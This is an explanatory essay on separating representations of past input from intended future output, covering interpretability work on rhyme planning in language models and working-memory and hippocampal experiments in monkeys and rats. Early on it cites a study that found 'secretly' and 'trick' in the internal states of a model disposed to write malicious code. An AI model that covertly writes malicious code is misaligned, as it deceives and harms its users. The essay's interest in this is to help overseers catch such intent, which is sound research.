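# Telling representations of the past from representations of intended futures inside models

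## What a model's internal states hold

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Before it produces each piece, it computes thousands of numbers for every position in the text so far. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such networks, have learned to interpret some of these numbers. Sometimes they can identify a word that the model will write only seven or eight words later. One explanation is that the model has planned to use that word. Another explanation is often possible, which is that the earlier text made the word likely and the numbers contain information about that text.

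The difference between a representation of the past and one of an intended future matters to people who oversee AI systems. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the internal states of a model disposed to write malicious code. These words might only represent something in the prompt, or they might be leading the model towards an act that an overseer still has time to stop.

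### From text to hidden states

A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each model family has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives its size as 262,208 for Google's Gemma-3, 151,936 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 128,256 for Meta's Llama-3. The tokenisers also split text differently. A comma followed by a line break is one token in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but two in Gemma-3. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the rhyme words in its data were single tokens for Gemma2, but only 51 per cent for Llama3 and Qwen3. The last word of a line may therefore span several tokens, and anyone looking for it inside a model has to say which token they mean.

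A model's prefix is all the text it has received or written up to a given point. The model turns each token of the prefix into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so a 20-token prefix gives 62 × 20 = 1,240 hidden states, each 5,376 numbers long.

The language models discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a transformer layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set out the step for layer ℓ. For position i, and leaving aside some rescaling, it comes to this:

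h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention(ℓ, i) + MLP(ℓ, i)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention brings in information from other positions. Both add to the state rather than overwriting it, so information from an early layer can remain in a later one. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Each layer has many attention heads, which run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It takes the dot product of the query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. It then adds the weighted sum of the corresponding values to the current hidden state. Some heads are very selective. Ma and Rui found one in layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B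 that, at the line break after a poem's first line, puts about 0.99 of its weight on the last word of that line.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the prefix and the model's trained weights completely determine the hidden state at a line break. Sion (2026) states the general point in *Before the Choice*: the future can affect a present computation only through information that the system already has. If a word can be decoded before it appears, the model or the researcher's instrument has computed it from earlier text. Every position in the second line can attend to the states at the line break, so something stored there could influence a word eight tokens later.

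To produce a token, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the latest position by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token with score s is exp(s) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, and appends it to the prefix. The model then repeats the computation for the new position. When tokens are drawn at random, the same prefix can lead to different endings, so the hidden states at the line break need not determine how the next line will end.

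According to Gurnee and colleagues, a hidden state in the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it has become a prediction of the next token. In the layers between, they also found words that were neither the current token nor the predicted one. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, they could read "halfway" and "done" from its internal states, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output.

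### One couplet, several readings

Ma and Rui asked models to complete rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and a suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." At the line break between them, the model's next word is "and", and "night" comes seven words later. Suppose a researcher can nevertheless read "night" from the hidden state at the line break.

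The state may hold only the sound of "fright", since attention has just carried information about that word to the line break. "Night" is a common word that rhymes with "fright" and suits its mood, so someone who knew only the sound and the mood would also guess "night" fairly often. Internal activity that represents something already seen or done is called a retrospective code. If the state holds nothing else, it contains no information about the second line.

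The state may also encode a prediction about how such poems continue. Poems about fear often turn to darkness, and a network trained on many poems could well have learned this pattern. The state would then be a forecast, representing what will probably come next without a plan to produce it. The same forecast could form while the model processed the first line of a couplet whose second line a person was writing.

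The state may instead hold a chosen ending. The ending is "chosen" if representing it makes the model more likely to write "night" than it would otherwise be. An intention, in this sense, is a representation of an output that steers the system towards producing that output. This definition does not depend on awareness or desire, though philosophers usually require more before calling something an intention.

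Forecasts and intentions are both prospective codes, meaning internal activity that represents something still to come, whatever brings it about. They are hard to separate in a language model writing a couplet because the model itself produces the lines it represents. A forecast that the line will end in "night" and an intention to end it with that word have the same content but different effects. Sion therefore asks separately whether a state has content about the future, whether the model is actively constructing that content, and whether the content influences the model's choice. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. Psychologists draw similar distinctions for people, and Sion builds on a 2014 taxonomy by Szpunar and colleagues that separates simulation, prediction, intention and planning.

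A plan adds intermediate steps to an intention, and Maar and colleagues divide planning into a forward and a backward part. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. Their basic definition is looser, requiring only that an early state encode some property of the later word; they add causation when they define successful planning. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. The phrase "dawn would end the" leads smoothly to "night", which might be backward planning or might equally be luck. A model could write "dawn" because frightened people hope for it, and only then arrive at "night" as a word that both makes sense and rhymes. Lookahead is the broader term for any computation about later steps that influences the next one, and it applies to networks that play games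 as well as to those that write verse.

A model can produce a good rhyme without representing "night" at the line break. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced how language models arrive at the rhyming word of a couplet. The larger models in their study did little planning at the start of the second line. Near its end, internal signals that the line was about to finish became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which held the rhyme sound. A model that works this way may represent "fright" only as a word from the previous line until just before it writes "night".

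### Several codes in one state

A hidden state can hold many properties at once, so it can hold a memory, a forecast and an intention together. A feature is a direction in a hidden state that stands for one recognisable property, and researchers usually treat the state as approximately a weighted sum of the features present in it. Under the superposition hypothesis, a state of 5,376 numbers could hold many more than 5,376 features by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, although Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has established this for large language models. Researchers find candidate features with auxiliary networks, then name each one after looking at the passages in which it is active. The name is a human judgement and doesn't show whether the feature concerns the past or the future, so a feature labelled "night" might concern a word just read or a word to come.

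Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a clear example of a state that represents both past and possible future text. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, they found features for the rhyme sound of "grab it", which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The state therefore represented a sound from the first line and at least two candidate words for the end of the second, only one of which the model wrote. Suppressing or replacing these features in the model itself changed the final word, which is evidence of intention in the thin sense. Lindsey and colleagues found such candidate words in about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether their tool had missed them in the other poems or the model had not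 planned ahead.

Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it is also active at the line break after the first line, but not at the one after the second. This pattern was regular across a sample of 100 couplets. It is evidence against a simple echo of the last word, which should appear at both breaks because both follow a word in "-ight". The feature could still represent either the sound just read, kept available for the next line, or the sound of a word to come. A comparable feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows no special activity at the line break, so a model can have a feature for a rhyme that isn't especially active at that position.

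### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from hidden states. Ma and Rui had models complete 1,200 couplets and recorded the hidden states. They used 1,000 of the couplets to train probes to predict the rhyme word the model went on to write, and kept the other 200 for checking. Each probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability for every token. A high score shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden states. Barez and colleagues point out that this information may be left over from earlier processing and have no further effect. A probe can also learn for itself that the sound of "fright" tends to go with "night". For both reasons, decoding a word does not show that the model planned it.

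Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run to see how the output changes. Ma and Rui reran the couplet with "fear" instead of "fright", then copied the hidden state at "fear" into the original run. The original second line began "and hoped that", which the patched model completed with "someone would appear". At the most effective layer, about 90% of Qwen3-32B's completions rhymed with "fear". This is causal evidence, but the swap changed the model's representation of a word already in the text. Testing for a chosen ending would require patching a later position, such as the line break, and even there the replacement state may carry the sound of the earlier word along with any new ending.

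Steering adds a chosen direction to a hidden state to push the output towards a property. The direction is often computed by subtraction. Maar and colleagues averaged the hidden states for 85 first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for 85 lines with another, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single position. Given a first line that ended in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote a second line that began "Soaring above" and ended in "sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words before the rhyme changed too, as one would expect from backward planning. Barez and colleagues caution that an added direction may affect several features at once, or work through pathways other than the intended one, so successful steering does not by itself show what the model was doing before the direction was added.

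## How working-memory experiments separate a remembered cue from a prepared response

Neurophysiologists met a similar problem in the 1970s, when they recorded from single neurons in monkeys that had to wait before they acted. In a delayed-response task, a light appears briefly on the left or the right, and after a few seconds the monkey earns a reward by reaching or looking to where the light was. The monkey has to keep something in mind during the delay, an ability psychologists call working memory. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* (Funahashi, 2017) reviews the early recordings. By 1971, researchers had found neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, that kept firing throughout the delay. In 1974, Niki found some that fired at different rates depending on which side the light had appeared.

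Suppose a neuron fires 30 times a second during the delay after a light on the right, and 10 times a second after a light on the left. Its activity may store where the light appeared, which would make it a retrospective code, or prepare the coming movement, which would make it a prospective one. In the simple task, every light on the right leads to a movement to the right, so both accounts predict the same rates on every correct trial, and more recordings of the same kind can't decide between them. The line break after "fright" poses a similar difficulty, because the sound of "fright" and a plan to write "night" nearly always occur together.

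### Crossing cue and response

Experiments can separate a remembered cue from a prepared response by making the same cue lead to different responses, and different cues to the same response. Many do this with saccades, the quick jumps that the eyes make from one point to another. On a pro-saccade trial, the monkey looks to where the cue was, and on an anti-saccade trial it looks to the opposite side. Two cue positions and two trial types give four conditions. The table shows invented firing rates for four neurons during the delay, in spikes per second.

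| Neuron | Left cue, left saccade | Left cue, right saccade | Right cue, left saccade | Right cue, right saccade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| D | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Separating the codes requires both pro-saccades and anti-saccades. Pro-saccades alone would give only the first and last columns of rates, where A and B look identical and C looks almost the same. Anti-saccades alone would also fail to separate the codes, because a left cue would always go with a right saccade.

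The cue effect is the average firing rate for right cues minus the average for left cues. The response effect is the same difference for right and left saccades. Neuron A has a cue effect of 20 and a response effect of 0, so it follows the cue. Neuron B has the opposite result, so it follows the response. Neuron C is mixed, with a cue effect of 25 − 13 = 12 and a response effect of 22 − 16 = 6.

Neuron D has no main effect of cue or response, but it fires three times as fast on anti-saccade trials as on pro-saccade trials. Its firing depends on the rule, which in this design is the interaction between cue and response. Real neurons can be sensitive to the rule too. *Primate antisaccade. II. Supplementary eye field neuronal activity predicts correct performance* reports that 73 per cent of the movement-related neurons in the supplementary eye field fired significantly more before anti-saccades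 than before pro-saccades.

The rate of a single mixed neuron is ambiguous, but a second mixed neuron can resolve the ambiguity. Let c be 1 for a right cue and 0 for a left one, and let r be 1 for a right saccade and 0 for a left one. Neuron C fires at 10 + 12c + 6r, and a second neuron, E, fires at 10 + 12c − 6r. The sum of their rates is 20 + 24c, which depends only on the cue, and the difference is 12r, which depends only on the saccade. Other neurons that received input from both could extract either the cue or the saccade, although C and E each mix the two.

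### What most prefrontal neurons follow

Niki and Watanabe ran the first experiment of this kind in 1976. As Funahashi describes it, they trained monkeys on three tasks using four windows. In the first, a light came on at the left or right window, and after a delay the monkey pressed that window. The second task was the same but used the upper and lower windows. In the third, the monkey had to press the right window after a light at the upper one, and the left window after a light at the lower one. If a neuron stored the cue and fired for "up" in the second task, it should also fire for upper lights in the third. If a neuron prepared the response and fired for "right" in the first task, it should also fire in the third when the monkey was about to press right. About 70 per cent of the neurons with selective delay activity followed the cue, and 30 per cent followed the response.

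Niki and Watanabe did not strictly control where the monkeys looked. In a later review, *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited*, Funahashi (2015) points out that a monkey might have kept looking at the place where the light had been. Gaze direction changes the firing of prefrontal neurons, so a neuron could have appeared to store the cue because the monkey was still looking at that place.

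Funahashi, Chafee and Goldman-Rakic (1993), in *Prefrontal neuronal activity in rhesus monkeys performing a delayed anti-saccade task*, removed this possibility by making two monkeys fixate a central spot until the delay was over. A cue appeared on the left or right for half a second, followed by a three-second delay. The monkey then had half a second to look towards the remembered place (a pro-saccade) or away from it (an anti-saccade), depending on the task. One neuron responded 98 milliseconds after a cue on the right and stayed active through the delay, both on pro-saccade trials and on anti-saccade trials, when the coming movement was to the left. The activity of 30 of 51 neurons (59 per cent) depended on the cue in this way. Others were more active before rightward saccades, wherever the cue had been.

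Two cue positions are too few to show how a neuron's firing varies around the visual field. In 2002, Takeda and Funahashi therefore used eight positions in an ordinary delayed-saccade task and four in a second task, in which the monkey had to look 90 degrees clockwise from the cue. For each neuron, they found the cue direction that produced the most delay activity in each task. This direction should be the same in both tasks if the neuron stored the cue, but differ by 90 degrees if it prepared the saccade. For example, a neuron that prepared saccades to three o'clock would respond most to a cue at three o'clock in the ordinary task and at twelve o'clock in the rotated one. Funahashi reports that 86 per cent of the neurons represented the cue and 13 per cent represented the saccade.

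In all of these experiments, retrospective codes outnumbered prospective ones in this part of the prefrontal cortex, at least for remembered places. Reviewers disagree about the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. Funahashi writes that most delay activity there follows the direction of the response. Tsutsui, Oyama and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats*, instead cite work with pro- and anti-saccades in which most parietal neurons followed the cue.

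### Expected objects and unpredictable movements

A prospective code does not have to represent a movement. Rainer, Rao and Miller (1999), in *Prospective Coding for Objects in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, tested whether neurons represent an object that a monkey expects to see. Over several months, two monkeys learned three pairs of pictures, S1 with C1, S2 with C2 and S3 with C3. On each trial, a sample picture appeared for half a second, followed by a one-second delay and then a test picture. If the test picture was the sample's partner, the monkey had to let go of a bar. In alternate blocks of trials, C1, C2 and C3 also served as samples, and the monkey had to wait for the same picture to appear again.

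The movement and the reward were the same on every trial, so neither could explain why a neuron's delay activity differed from one sample to another. Comparing blocks then separated memory of the sample from expectation of the target. A neuron that stored the sample should respond differently to S1 and C1, which are different pictures, whereas one that represented the expected target should respond the same way to both, because C1 is the correct choice after either.

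Rainer and colleagues recorded 347 neurons and focused on 87 that were selective both while the sample was on the screen and during the delay. They called a neuron prospective if its firing rate varied with the target and this variation did not differ detectably between the two tasks. Eleven of the 87 (13 per cent) met the criterion while the sample was visible, and 26 (30 per cent) did during the delay. The criterion is fairly loose, since noise in a neuron's activity may hide a difference between tasks, and Rainer and colleagues call the division into categories "somewhat artificial". But the average activity of all 87 neurons also shifted from reflecting the sample towards reflecting the target. Early in the trial, similar samples produced similar activity, whereas in the last part of the delay, activity was similar for samples whose targets looked alike.

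The monkeys' mistakes also suggested that they were anticipating the cue's partner rather than remembering the cue. The cues S1 and S2 resembled each other, and so did C2 and C3, the partners of S2 and S3. After S3, the monkeys often accepted C2 by mistake. If they had confused S1 with S2 in memory, they would also have often accepted C2 after S1, but they seldom did.

This is good evidence of a prospective code, but not of an intention. The experimenter chose the test picture, and on some trials it was not the sample's partner. The neurons could have represented a forecast of the picture, or a template to compare with whatever appeared. Months of training had also linked each sample to its partner, so seeing S1 might have called up C1, much as the word "fright" might call up "night".

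Neurons can learn to anticipate in this way by a simple rule. Brea, Gaál and colleagues (2016), in *Prospective Coding by Spiking Neurons*, simulated a neuron with some fixed inputs, which respond to an event, and some adjustable inputs, which are active beforehand. The adjustable inputs grow stronger when they fire shortly before the neuron does. After training, the rate r that they produce at time t is proportional to a discounted sum of later activity:

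r(t) ∝ ∫₀^∞ exp(−s/T) x(t + s) ds

Here x(t + s) is the firing that the event usually causes s seconds later, and T determines how far ahead the neuron anticipates. The learning rule had a time constant of only 9 milliseconds, but T reached 600 milliseconds in one simulation because the neuron also learned to predict its own earlier predictions. Its firing rate rose as the event approached, as it did in some neurons in Rainer and colleagues' monkeys. The rise was smaller when the event occurred on only half of the trials. The simulated neuron therefore represents the average outcome of past trials, and a rising firing rate before an event does not show that the event was chosen.

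Experimenters can also rule out motor preparation by withholding the information needed to plan a movement. In the task described in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* (Alleman, Panichello and colleagues, 2024), monkeys remembered colours and reported one by looking at the matching point on a colour wheel. The wheel appeared in a new orientation on every trial, so until it appeared, green could lie in any direction. Activity that distinguished green from blue during the delay therefore could not be preparation for a particular saccade, but it could still represent a decision to report green, which is also a prospective code.

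In *Dissociating the Contributions of Frontal Eye Field Activity to Spatial Working Memory*, Jonikaitis, Noudoost and Moore (2023) gave monkeys two tasks that required them to remember a cued place during a delay, after which two targets appeared. In the "Look" task, the monkey looked at the target in the remembered place, and in the "Avoid" task, it looked at the other one. On Avoid trials, the monkey had to remember the cue but could not know where it would have to look until the targets appeared. The researchers then used a drug to silence the frontal eye field, a region that helps to launch saccades, on one side of the brain, which affected the opposite half of the visual field.

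In the Look task, accuracy fell by 11 to 17 percentage points when the cue was in the affected half. In the Avoid task, accuracy did not change significantly when the cue was in that half and the saccade went to the other. When the cue was in the unaffected half and the saccade went into the affected one, accuracy fell by about 7.5 points, though the drop varied between the two monkeys. Many neurons in this region fire throughout the delay, so recordings from an ordinary task would have suggested that they store the memory, but silencing them mainly impaired the movement. However, the drug acted throughout the trial, so the experiment does not isolate the role of delay activity, and Jonikaitis and colleagues acknowledge that a harder task might have revealed a memory deficit.

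### When the animal makes a mistake

Errors separate a remembered cue from a prepared response without any change of task. If the cue was on the right and the monkey looks left, activity typical of right-cue trials suggests a stored cue, and activity typical of left-saccade trials suggests a prepared response. In the anti-saccade task, Funahashi and colleagues described a neuron whose activity fit a stored cue. On some anti-saccade trials with a cue on the right, the monkey wrongly looked right, and the neuron fired during the delay just as it had when the monkey correctly looked left, although the cue and the rule were the same and only the movement differed.

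On error trials, activity that follows the cue when the response goes elsewhere is strong evidence of a retrospective code. Activity that follows the mistaken response is harder to interpret, because the neuron may prepare movements or the monkey may have misremembered the cue, in which case a pure memory neuron would also match the wrong response. Often there is also little activity to analyze. Funahashi reports that in the ordinary delayed-saccade task, delay activity was absent or broke off early on error trials. Well-trained monkeys also make few mistakes, and the monkeys studied by Rainer and colleagues made too few for any analysis of neural activity on those trials.

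Alleman and colleagues got further by asking when in the trial the neural activity went wrong. Their monkeys saw two colours, one above the other, and after a delay a signal told them which one to report. A second delay followed before the wheel appeared. Sometimes a monkey reported the other colour, which the researchers call a swap error. They estimated that one monkey did this on 8 to 19 per cent of trials and the other on 4 to 8 per cent. They used correct trials to fit a model of how the neurons' combined activity depended on the two colours and their positions. With this model, they predicted what the activity would be if the monkey had the colours right and what it would be if the monkey had mixed them up.

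Before the signal, there was no strong evidence in either monkey that the colours had changed places. After it, activity on swap trials resembled one of the mistaken patterns with an estimated probability of 67 to 79 per cent in one monkey and 74 to 88 per cent in the other. This suggests that the monkeys had generally remembered both colours correctly but selected the wrong one. In the second delay, before the monkey could have prepared the saccade, the activity was closer to what it was going to report than to what it had been told to report. This kind of reasoning requires a correct answer to compare with the response, so it does not apply directly to a language model that can end a line in any way.

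### Codes that change during the delay

The analyses so far give each neuron a single label for the whole delay. A decoder, a probe applied to the combined activity of many neurons, can test whether the code changes during that time. In cross-temporal decoding, researchers train a decoder on activity from one moment and test it at every other moment. If it works throughout, the code is stable. If a decoder trained at 500 milliseconds fails at 2,000, but another trained at 2,000 succeeds, the information is still present but encoded differently.

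If a decoder trained on activity during the cue fails during the delay, that does not show that a memory has turned into a plan. *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a task in which a cue set off a series of distinct activity patterns. The pattern that settled during the delay was effectively orthogonal to the one the cue first produced, so a decoder trained on the first would detect almost nothing in the second. The brain may have been storing the same cue in a new format. Crossed conditions also help separate memory from planning. A decoder trained to distinguish left from right on pro-saccade trials should give the side of the cue on anti-saccade trials if it relies on activity representing the cue, and the opposite side if it relies on activity representing the saccade.

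Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, tried to separate the parts of a neural code that changed during a memory task. Their monkeys saw a target, waited one second, saw a distracting square somewhere else, waited another second and then looked at where the target had been. Decoders trained on the first delay failed on the second, and vice versa. Because the distractor was the last event that predicted when the monkey could move, Tang and colleagues suspected that saccade preparation began after it and that the preparatory activity was added to the existing memory activity.

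They treated the average activity of 226 neurons for seven target positions as a mixture of two hidden patterns, M and P, and looked for the mixture that made the two as independent as possible. Scaled so that each pattern has its full strength in the delay where it is larger, their solution was roughly:

first delay = M + 0.12P

second delay = 0.65M + P

Each pattern defines a subspace, a set of directions within the 226-dimensional space of firing rates. The sum and difference of neurons C and E are a two-neuron version of the same idea. In the M subspace, a decoder identified the target's position in about 60 per cent of cases in the first delay and 40 per cent in the second, where chance was 14 per cent. In the P subspace, the decoder could identify the position only after the distractor, in about 43 per cent of cases.

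Tang and colleagues interpreted M as working memory and P as motor preparation. As evidence, they found a correlation of 0.62 between P and a pattern extracted from the last 150 milliseconds before the saccade. But the monkey always looked at the place it had remembered, so the experiment did not vary the remembered place and the planned saccade independently. The labels therefore depend on P's timing and its resemblance to activity just before a saccade. A second memory code that formed after the distraction would have had the same timing, though it would have been less likely to resemble that activity.

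The same data cast doubt on counting neurons by type. Only 14 of the 226 neurons contributed almost exclusively to one subspace, and neurons that contributed strongly to one tended to contribute strongly to the other. A 70/30 per cent split may therefore describe which influence was larger in each neuron rather than two separate populations.

The count also depends on when in the trial the experimenter measures activity. In later work, Takeda and Funahashi had monkeys make saccades at 90 degrees to the cue and followed the combined activity of prefrontal neurons through the trial. *Neural Evidence for Different Types of Position Coding Strategies in Spatial Working Memory* (Purg, Starc and colleagues, 2022) summarises their finding that the activity first represented the direction of the cue and later that of the coming saccade. An average over the whole delay would merge the two stages.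 The monkeys could recode the cue during the delay because they knew the rule from the start. If the experimenter revealed the rule only at the end of the delay, the code would probably stay retrospective for longer. In the hippocampus, too, firing can depend on both the route an animal has taken and the one it is about to take.

Attention complicates the distinction further, because a monkey attending to where a cue had appeared may produce activity that looks like memory, and one attending to the goal of its next saccade may produce activity that looks like preparation. *Representation of Attended Versus Remembered Locations in Prefrontal Cortex* describes an experiment that partly separated an attended place from a remembered one, and says that a complete separation is probably impossible.

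### Evidence from people

In human brain imaging, a difference in task difficulty can easily be mistaken for a difference in neural code. Purg and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In the first, participants either looked to a remembered place, and so could plan their response during the delay, or picked out whichever of two marks was in a new place, and so could not. The frontal eye fields were more active during the delay when planning was possible, and part of the parietal cortex was more active when it was not. But the task that prevented planning also required only a rough memory of the place. The second, later study matched the difficulty of a similar pair of tasks, and the difference in activity disappeared.

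Purg and colleagues kept the required precision and the kind of response the same in both conditions. Participants saw a red disc for a tenth of a second, waited almost ten seconds and used a joystick to move a grey disc to where the red one had been. In one condition the grey disc always started in the centre, so they could prepare the movement. In the other it started at an unpredictable place, and a prepared movement would have been wrong. The analysis covered 23 people in a first experiment and 37 in a second. Brain activity was higher in motor and premotor areas when participants could prepare the movement, and higher in parietal regions when they could not.

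Purg and colleagues conclude that people use complementary strategies depending on what the task demands. Participants in the predictable condition could have held both the position and the movement in mind, and each code would be a useful backup for the other. Functional imaging can't show whether one person held both at the same moment, because it averages over many neurons and several seconds.

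The expected use of a memory may also affect how the brain stores it. In *Remember how to use it*, Pilacinski, Höller-Wallscheid and Lindner (2020) asked people to remember positions for a later comparison. Participants knew in advance whether they would answer by hand or aloud, but they could not prepare the answer. Memory-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex still depended on the kind of response they expected to give.

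## Routes taken and routes ahead in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, supports navigation and the memory of events. It contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, the cell's place field. By recording many place cells at once, researchers can estimate a rat's location from its brain activity alone. The estimate usually stays close to the rat's actual position, but sometimes it jumps elsewhere, such as to a maze arm that the rat left a minute ago and may be about to enter again.

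### From spikes to a position

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, describe a standard way to estimate a cell's firing rate at each position. They divided an arena into squares 2 cm wide, counted each cell's spikes in each square, and divided the count by the time the rat had spent there. They used only periods when the rat was moving faster than 5 cm a second.

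Let fᵢ(x) be the firing rate of cell i at position x, and let nᵢ be the number of spikes it fires in a window of τ seconds. The method assumes that the cells fire independently, that their spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, and that all positions are equally likely beforehand. The probability that the activity represents position x is then:

P(x) = U(x) / Σ U(y), summed over all positions y

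U(x) = [∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ] × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

The first factor favours places where the active cells usually fire. The second counts against places where the recorded cells fire a lot in total, since silence there would be surprising. In an invented example, one cell fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and twice a second in the right arm, and another does the reverse. The second factor is then the same for both arms, so if the first cell fires one spike and the other none, the left arm gets a probability of 20/22, or 91 per cent. Another spike from the first cell raises it to 400/404, or 99 per cent. Pfeiffer and Foster used windows of 250 milliseconds to follow a moving rat and 20 milliseconds to decode brief events while it stood still.

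Researchers train the decoder on a running rat and then apply it to a resting one. If the first cell also fired at rest for an unrelated reason, such as the taste of food, the decoder would still output the left arm, because its probabilities must add up to 1. As Johnson (2008) warns in *On the use of cognitive maps*, decoding alone cannot distinguish random firing from a well-formed representation of another place.

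One check is whether successive position estimates form a path. Pfeiffer and Foster accepted an event only if the estimate moved less than 20 cm from one step to the next, continued for at least ten steps and covered at least 40 cm. They shuffled the cells' identities or shifted their place fields, 5,000 times each. For all 2,028 accepted events, fewer than 2 per cent of the shuffled versions met these criteria. Such orderly paths would be very unlikely if the cells stopped corresponding to places when the rat was at rest. However, the decoder gives only a position, and a rat could represent the same position while remembering a visit or preparing for one.

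### Origins and destinations

A place cell's firing in a running rat can depend on more than the rat's position. In 2000, Wood and colleagues recorded from rats that alternated between left and right turns at the end of a shared central path. Some cells fired at different rates on that path depending on the next turn. The review *Hippocampal Signatures of Episodic Memory* argues that a cell that fires at a place in one situation and not in another can't be representing location alone.

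A rat that alternates between the left and right arms of a maze has always just come from the right when it is about to turn left. A cell's activity at that point could therefore be a retrospective code for the last arm or a prospective code for the next one. Neurophysiologists faced the same ambiguity in monkeys making only pro-saccades.

Frank and colleagues, also in 2000, used a W-shaped maze with three parallel arms joined at one end. When the rat returns to the centre arm from the left or the right, its destination is the same, so a difference in firing must depend on where it came from. When it runs back out along the centre arm, its destination varies, but on correct trials the alternation rule still determines the next arm from the last one.

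Ferbinteanu and Shapiro (2003) used a plus-shaped maze with two starting arms and two goal arms to separate firing that depends on where an animal is going from firing that depends on where it came from. On a starting arm, if firing differs between trials with the same start but different goals, it depends on the destination. On a goal arm, if firing differs between trials with the same goal but different starts, it depends on the origin. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2020) cites this experiment and two others as evidence for both kinds of firing.

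Rats may also lean or slow down before a turn, which could change a cell's firing without memory or planning. *Hierarchical organization of context in the hippocampal episodic code* reports that running speed, head direction and sideways position did not explain most of the difference between journeys through the same places, and that a classifier could identify the journey from the cells' combined activity. Reward history is harder to rule out. If food stays at the east goal for several trials, a cell that fires when the rat is heading east might represent the coming destination or where the rat has recently eaten.

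### Activity ahead of the animal

In 2007, Johnson and Redish reported that decoded positions ran ahead of a rat at a choice point. Johnson's dissertation describes the experiments in detail. In one task, rats ran through four T-shaped junctions in a sequence that changed each day, and found food on one side after the last junction. In the other, a low tone meant food was on the left and a high tone meant it was on the right. The recordings were of 237 cells from three rats over four sessions.

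When a rat paused at the main choice point, the estimated position sometimes moved away from the animal and swept down one arm, then down the other. These sweeps lasted about 0.15 seconds each and took up about 9 per cent of the time at the choice point. They averaged 0.7 per lap, ranging from 0.2 to 1.1 across sessions, so many laps had none. The estimate almost never spread into both arms at once, as it might if the activity became less precise. The sweeps tended to go the way the rat was moving, but some went left while it moved right. They also occurred after a wrong turn, when the rat did not hear the sound that usually announced food and was about to go back.

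These findings suggest that the hippocampus represented each arm separately before the rat entered it. They don't show whether the rat compared the arms, because a comparison would require a signal of how good each arm was, and the decoder gives only positions. Pfeiffer and Foster add that it had been hard to show that such activity predicts behaviour, partly because researchers had recorded too few cells.

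In their own experiment, they recorded up to 250 cells at once in each of four rats. The arena was 2 metres square and had 36 small wells in the floor. A rat found chocolate milk alternately in an unpredictable well and in a home well, which stayed the same for the session but moved each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the unpredictable wells never repeated, so each trip home was a new combination of start and goal.

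While the rats stood still, Pfeiffer and Foster decoded brief paths lasting about a tenth of a second and covering 40 to 199 cm. Most coincided with sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus. Researchers call such compressed sequences replay, because the earliest examples repeated routes the animal had run. Pfeiffer and Foster compared each decoded path with the rat's actual movements by drawing rings around the animal at 2 cm intervals and measuring the angle between the points where the two paths first crossed each ring. Paths decoded while the rat was away from home ended at the home well more often than anywhere else, and they lay closer to the route the rat was about to take than to the one it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials, when the rat could not have been repeating an earlier run over the whole route.

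As a rat runs, its hippocampus shows a theta rhythm of about eight cycles a second. Place cells represent the rat's current position early in each cycle and positions further ahead later in it. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that these sequences reached further ahead on journeys to distant goals than to near ones, and that they predicted the destination. When the rats arrived at a goal, the sequences reached a similar distance ahead wherever the journey had begun, which suggests that this distance depends on the destination rather than the origin.

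*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction*, a preprint from August 2025, tested whether the direction of a sweep reflects only where the animal is facing or moving. It used the Honeycomb maze, where head direction, movement direction and goal direction can differ, and concluded that sweeps indicate the goal. A sweep towards the goal may still be a forecast. *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences* (Parra-Barrero and Cheng, 2023) treats the sequences as learned predictions.

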